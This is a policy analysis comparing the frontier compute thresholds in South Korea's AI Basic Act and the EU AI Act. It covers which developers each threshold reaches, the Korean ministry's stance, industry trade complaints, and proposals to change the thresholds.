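Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act also treats domestic and foreign companies alike, so a Korean company whose system met all three conditions would have the same safety duties as OpenAI.

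Location does matter under Article 36 of the Korean act. A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative once it is large enough. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the final thresholds. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (662 million dollars) in the previous year
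- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (6.6 million dollars) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

The duty to appoint a representative can also apply to a company that the science ministry has fined for ignoring an order. Failing to appoint one carries the same maximum fine as other breaches of the act.

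Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, a report on the ministry's briefing of 17 September 2025, gives the two companies as examples of those subject to the duty. Google has long had a Korean subsidiary and OpenAI opened one that month, so whether the duty applies may depend on which company in each group operates the service. The representative can be a Korean law firm. The ministry took the revenue thresholds from Korea's existing laws on online services and personal data, so foreign internet companies already knew them.

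*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that this duty in Article 36 singles out foreign firms, and argues that it should apply to any provider of a high-impact system. The article's wording does single out foreign firms, but the paper exaggerates the burden. The representative handles duties that Korean companies also have, and the ministry can already deliver an order to a company in Seoul, so the extra cost to a foreign company is that of the representative.

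The EU similarly requires developers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there, but regardless of their revenue. The only exception is for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. A Japanese company with a few European customers could therefore need a representative in the EU long before it needed one in South Korea.

### Who is above each threshold

The table sorts the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, by the developer's home country.

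| Home country | Developers | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia | 26 | 2 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | 4 | 0 |
| France | Mistral | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea and Japan | None | 0 | 0 |

For the EU, 31 of the 33 models are foreign. For South Korea, all of them are.

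The two models above the Korean threshold are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (bounded by assumption), so it would stay above the threshold even if the estimate were three times too high. Whether Claude Opus 4 is above the threshold is much less certain, because Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (bounded by assumption) but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. Another eight American models on the list have no numerical estimate, so the true number above 10^26 may be higher than two.

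The list could overstate the American share of the group. Epoch AI searched most thoroughly among companies known to own enough hardware, nearly all of them American, and looked only briefly at others. It did check public leaderboards, including two focused on China, for strong models from lesser-known developers. It also found 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they are above it. On the other hand, the EU's duties apply only to models on the EU market, and some of the Chinese models may never have been offered there.

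The list is also more than a year old. Mistral Large 4 probably belongs on it now, which would bring the number of European models to three, but American and Chinese developers have released many more in the same period. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

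Far more European models appear at lower levels of compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted 45 models from the EU and 41 from the United Kingdom above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU's basic duties normally begin. More than half of all models above that level were American, and a quarter were Chinese. The EU's basic duties therefore apply to many European developers, but its frontier duties probably apply only to Mistral.

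South Korea also produces notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. It originally counted five from South Korea, but the science ministry asked for a check, and Digital Today reports that the number will rise to eight. In August 2026 the ministry announced that Epoch AI had also listed the latest models from all four teams in the national competition, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). A model can qualify as notable through record results, citations, wide use or high cost, none of which requires 10^25 FLOP. The ministry can therefore present its national models as world-class even though its own frontier rule covers none of them.

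In the EU, American companies also receive much of the regulator's attention. Shortly before the rules for general-purpose models took effect, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of the models concerned. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Nationality isn't needed to explain why the Commission chose these two companies, since the incidents involved their models.

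### The Korean ministry's view that no model is covered

South Korea's science ministry has said that its frontier rule covers no existing models, Korean or foreign. At a September 2025 briefing, it said that none met the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though the government expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government still believed no model met the criteria when the act took effect in January 2026.

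The September statement is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI had released seven months earlier. The ministry may have considered only totals that developers had published, and xAI does not appear to have published one. That would be a cautious way to apply the law, but it could miss models the law covers. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, data sizes or training times for several of their largest systems.

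The January statement is easier to defend because it concerned all three conditions, not just compute. But xAI had by then released Grok 4, which it presented as one of the strongest models in the world. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (bounded by assumption). To conclude that Grok 4 did not meet all three conditions, the ministry would have to doubt that estimate or consider the model unlikely to cause serious harm.

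No later official statement seems to name a covered model or repeat that there are none. The January view would be very hard to maintain at the end of 2026. The main projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with about ten in a conservative scenario where investment stalls and 80 in an aggressive one. According to 박's *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (2026), some people now describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. Such a model would almost certainly meet the condition about advanced technology.

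The ministry has not yet had to decide because it is generally postponing both investigations and fines during the grace period, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. When the period ends, the ministry will need a list of likely candidates, and the first candidates on it will probably be American.

### Why South Korea chose 10^26

The ministry says it took the number from the United States. Asia Business Daily reports that the threshold reflects a US national security memorandum, and President Biden's executive order had used the same figure. The ministry knew that the EU's threshold was stricter, but it chose the US one, which covered fewer models.

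That choice fits the ministry's description of its approach as "minimum regulation". Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the law started from "the most basic level of global consensus" and was meant to let people use AI with trust. Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that Korean lawmakers like to say 80 to 90 percent of the act promotes the industry instead of restricting it. The government could have both copied the American figure and wanted light regulation, since that figure was the lighter one available.

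A wish to protect Korean developers does not explain the ministry's high threshold well, because every Korean model with a public compute estimate in 2025 was also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The companies that gained from the higher threshold were foreign. On Epoch AI's list, at least 23 models are between the two thresholds, and 16 of those are American. If the ministry had wanted to burden foreign companies and spare Korean ones, 10^25 would have been the better choice.

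The suspicion is more plausible for later models. The ministry had just launched a competition to build models close to the world's best, and it could expect them to need more compute each year. A threshold of 10^26 leaves them room to grow for several years, whereas the planned frontier project could cross 10^25 within weeks of getting its chips. In September 2026, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote that slowing down is a different matter for a country that is still catching up than for one in the lead. He wanted South Korea to accelerate research and industrial use while keeping "brakes" that work, 박 reports. These remarks came a year after his ministry chose the threshold and are not evidence of why it chose that number.

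### How the EU threshold came to reach Mistral

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The paper gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of what the rules cover.

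Some of the strongest opposition to binding rules for foundation models came from inside the EU. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral had lobbied for much the same thing, with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The German developer Aleph Alpha also opposed strict rules. The companies argued that heavy obligations would hurt young European companies more than large American ones, which could afford compliance staff.

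The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 included the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which at the time separated American models from European ones quite neatly. The models on Epoch AI's list that developers had announced by then, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, were all American. Mistral's largest model was Mixtral 8x7B, which it released the same week. That model has about 13 billion active parameters. Assuming Mistral used at most 15 trillion training tokens, training took no more than about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold.

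That separation lasted less than three months. Mistral launched Mistral Large in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was slightly above 10^25 FLOP. In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run would cost about $10 million at the EU threshold and about $104 million at the American one. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and added 50% for bugs and failed attempts. Many companies could afford $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more developers than it expected, and guessed that Mistral was already among them. Clark's arithmetic was sound, though Anthropic had an interest in the outcome.

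This history gives little support to the idea that the EU designed its threshold to target foreign developers. The American threshold of 10^26 was already public when the negotiators met, and adopting it would have kept European developers out of the frontier category for years. The negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower, despite pressure from three large member states and the company with the most to lose. The opponents did win the code of practice and the open-source exemptions, but American and Chinese developers can use both too.

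The negotiators wanted a threshold that would cover the most capable models of 2023, so they could foresee that the duties would apply first to American companies, and some of them probably found that politically convenient. This weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss, but any test for the most capable models would have had the same result that year.

### The complaint that a compute test discriminates

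American industry's most detailed complaint is about South Korea, although the EU threshold covers many more American models. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, commented on the draft Korean decree in autumn 2025. It argued that a compute threshold would fall disproportionately on American developers and leave out Korean and Chinese competitors. It said this could conflict with South Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and KORUS, its free trade agreement with the United States.

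CCIA's main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. CCIA argues that it is as capable as models South Korea would regulate and falls outside the rule only because it used less compute. The example is weak against the Korean threshold because DeepSeek-V3 was roughly comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (bounded by assumption) and which also falls outside the Korean rule. It works better against the EU threshold, since GPT-4o would be presumed to pose systemic risk and DeepSeek-V3 would not.

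A trade case would have to show more than the developers' nationalities. Under WTO rules on services, identical treatment can still be discriminatory if it changes the conditions of competition in favor of domestic suppliers of similar services. The United States would have to show that models above and below the threshold are similar, and that the safety duties put the larger ones at a real disadvantage. CCIA made the second point harder to prove by conceding that the duties are "not onerous" and in line with what the industry does voluntarily. Bringing a case would also be strange while the ministry maintains that the rule covers no one.

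CCIA also objected to the drafting of the Korean test, which applies to AI systems rather than the underlying models. A company that builds five products on one model might therefore have to assess the same risks five times. That would burden companies with many products, and several of those companies are American. CCIA also wanted the ministry to exempt fine-tuned models and review the threshold regularly.

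The final decree of January 2026 matches CCIA's request on one point. It puts the conditions about advanced technology and serious harm in the binding text, whereas in the draft they appeared only in guidelines. The ministry may have had its own reasons, but the change narrows the rule for the American companies most likely to meet the compute condition.

The US government's public guidance is milder than the industry's complaint. The International Trade Administration describes South Korea as an attractive market and advises exporters to check whether their products count as large-scale advanced AI. It expects the rules on labeling AI-generated content to be their most immediate concern. In November 2025 the two governments agreed that South Korea's digital rules, including those on network fees and platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. American officials could use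 that commitment against Article 32 once the ministry starts to apply the article.

Korean companies also complain about the AI Basic Act, but about parts other than the frontier rule. In a December 2025 survey cited by Lee, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. They object to unclear definitions of high-impact AI and to the amount of paperwork, which they face regardless of their models' compute. The law as a whole therefore burdens domestic companies at least as much as foreign ones, and the frontier rule is the only part that applies to no Korean company.

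### Whether compute tracks capability or origin

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds measure capability, and that American companies exceed them because they build the most capable models. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. If that is right, a rule for the most capable models will cover mostly American companies even if it doesn't target them by nationality.

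Motif 3, the Korean model that the ministry eliminated from its competition in August 2026, is a good test of this reply. Kan and colleagues report that its developer has fewer than 30 staff and had raised only 17 million dollars. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about 15 million dollars, a seventh of Clark's figure for a single run of 10^26 FLOP. Motif used state-funded chips, which probably limited training to less than 10^25 FLOP. Yet Motif 3 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling, which Kan and colleagues consider the best American open models.

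A home model can therefore be strong and still stay below both thresholds. But Motif 3 ranked only tenth on the index, and the experts and users both placed it last among the four teams' models. Nvidia and Thinking Machines are also an easier comparison than OpenAI or Anthropic because, as Kan and colleagues point out, neither makes open models its main business. Motif 3 is evidence that compute is a poor predictor of how models rank below the top, but weaker evidence that a small developer can reach the top without a lot of compute.

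Compute is least reliable as a guide to capability when the models come from different years. GPT-4o was trained with about 24 times as much compute as SK Telecom's A.X K2, but scored about 3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam when the test came out in early 2025. A.X K2 scored 27.8 percent in 2026. The comparison favors A.X K2 because the test's makers selected questions that GPT-4o and other models of the time got wrong, and because A.X K2 can reason at length before it answers. Even so, a Korean model well below the EU threshold can now do things that models well above it could not do two years earlier.

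Whether the compute thresholds should rise or fall depends on their purpose. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous models ought to fall too. That would bring in Korean, Japanese and European developers. If the aim is to pick out the few most advanced models at any time, the threshold ought to rise, and the group it covers will stay mostly American. The EU's legal definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, and South Korea's condition about the most advanced technology both point towards a rising threshold. But the harms that both laws list, such as cyberattacks, are an argument for lowering it.

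### Proposals to change the thresholds

The European Commission is under pressure to update its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to act. The Commission had not committed to doing so, but its research centre had done some preparatory work, publishing six studies in October 2025 on questions such as compute thresholds, benchmarks and the reach of a model (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). As of early December 2026, the threshold has not changed.

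Raising the threshold even modestly would probably remove every European developer from the presumption. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, 12 are at or above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 11 are American and one is Chinese. Both Mistral models on the list would drop out, and so would Mistral Large 4, whose estimated range ends at 2.5 × 10^25. At 10^26, only two American models would remain, plus any of the eight models without estimates that reach that level. European governments that want relief for their own industry have a good reason to support a higher threshold, but the frontier category would then include no European developers, and American companies could complain about the EU with more justification than they have now.

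Keeping the threshold fixed would gradually have the opposite effect. As chips improve, a 10^25 FLOP training run gets cheaper, and developers in more countries can afford one. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that regulators who keep a fixed threshold will have to cope with a rapidly growing number of models. For the EU, that would mean more notifications from companies far behind the leaders, including European ones, and probably more requests for exemption.

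A third group wants the EU to check developers' figures more carefully. In November 2026, several civil society organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about AI safety. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification could matter most for developers close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, such as Mistral, because a modest error in the count could decide whether their models are above it. The largest American models clearly exceed the threshold, even without an audit.

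South Korea may add a test that does not depend on compute. On 3 August 2026 Kim Sung-won, a member of the opposition People Power Party, and nine colleagues, together the minimum number of sponsors, introduced a bill to let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors consider the present law too general to deal with cyber threats from powerful models, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bill does not appear to have passed. It was one of nine introduced within about six weeks to amend the act. Another, from the governing Democratic Party, would make companies define in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do.

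If it did pass, a Korean model could come under frontier duties with far less than 10^26 FLOP. The cybersecurity model that the ministry has commissioned from a group led by Naver Cloud would be an obvious candidate. So would foreign models with strong hacking skills, whatever their developers disclose about compute. CCIA and ITIF both want South Korea to judge AI by what it can do or how it performs in use. Designation would partly do that, but it would also give officials more discretion. A company can dispute a FLOP count with its own records, but would find it harder to prove that the ministry had treated it differently from a national champion the ministry funds.
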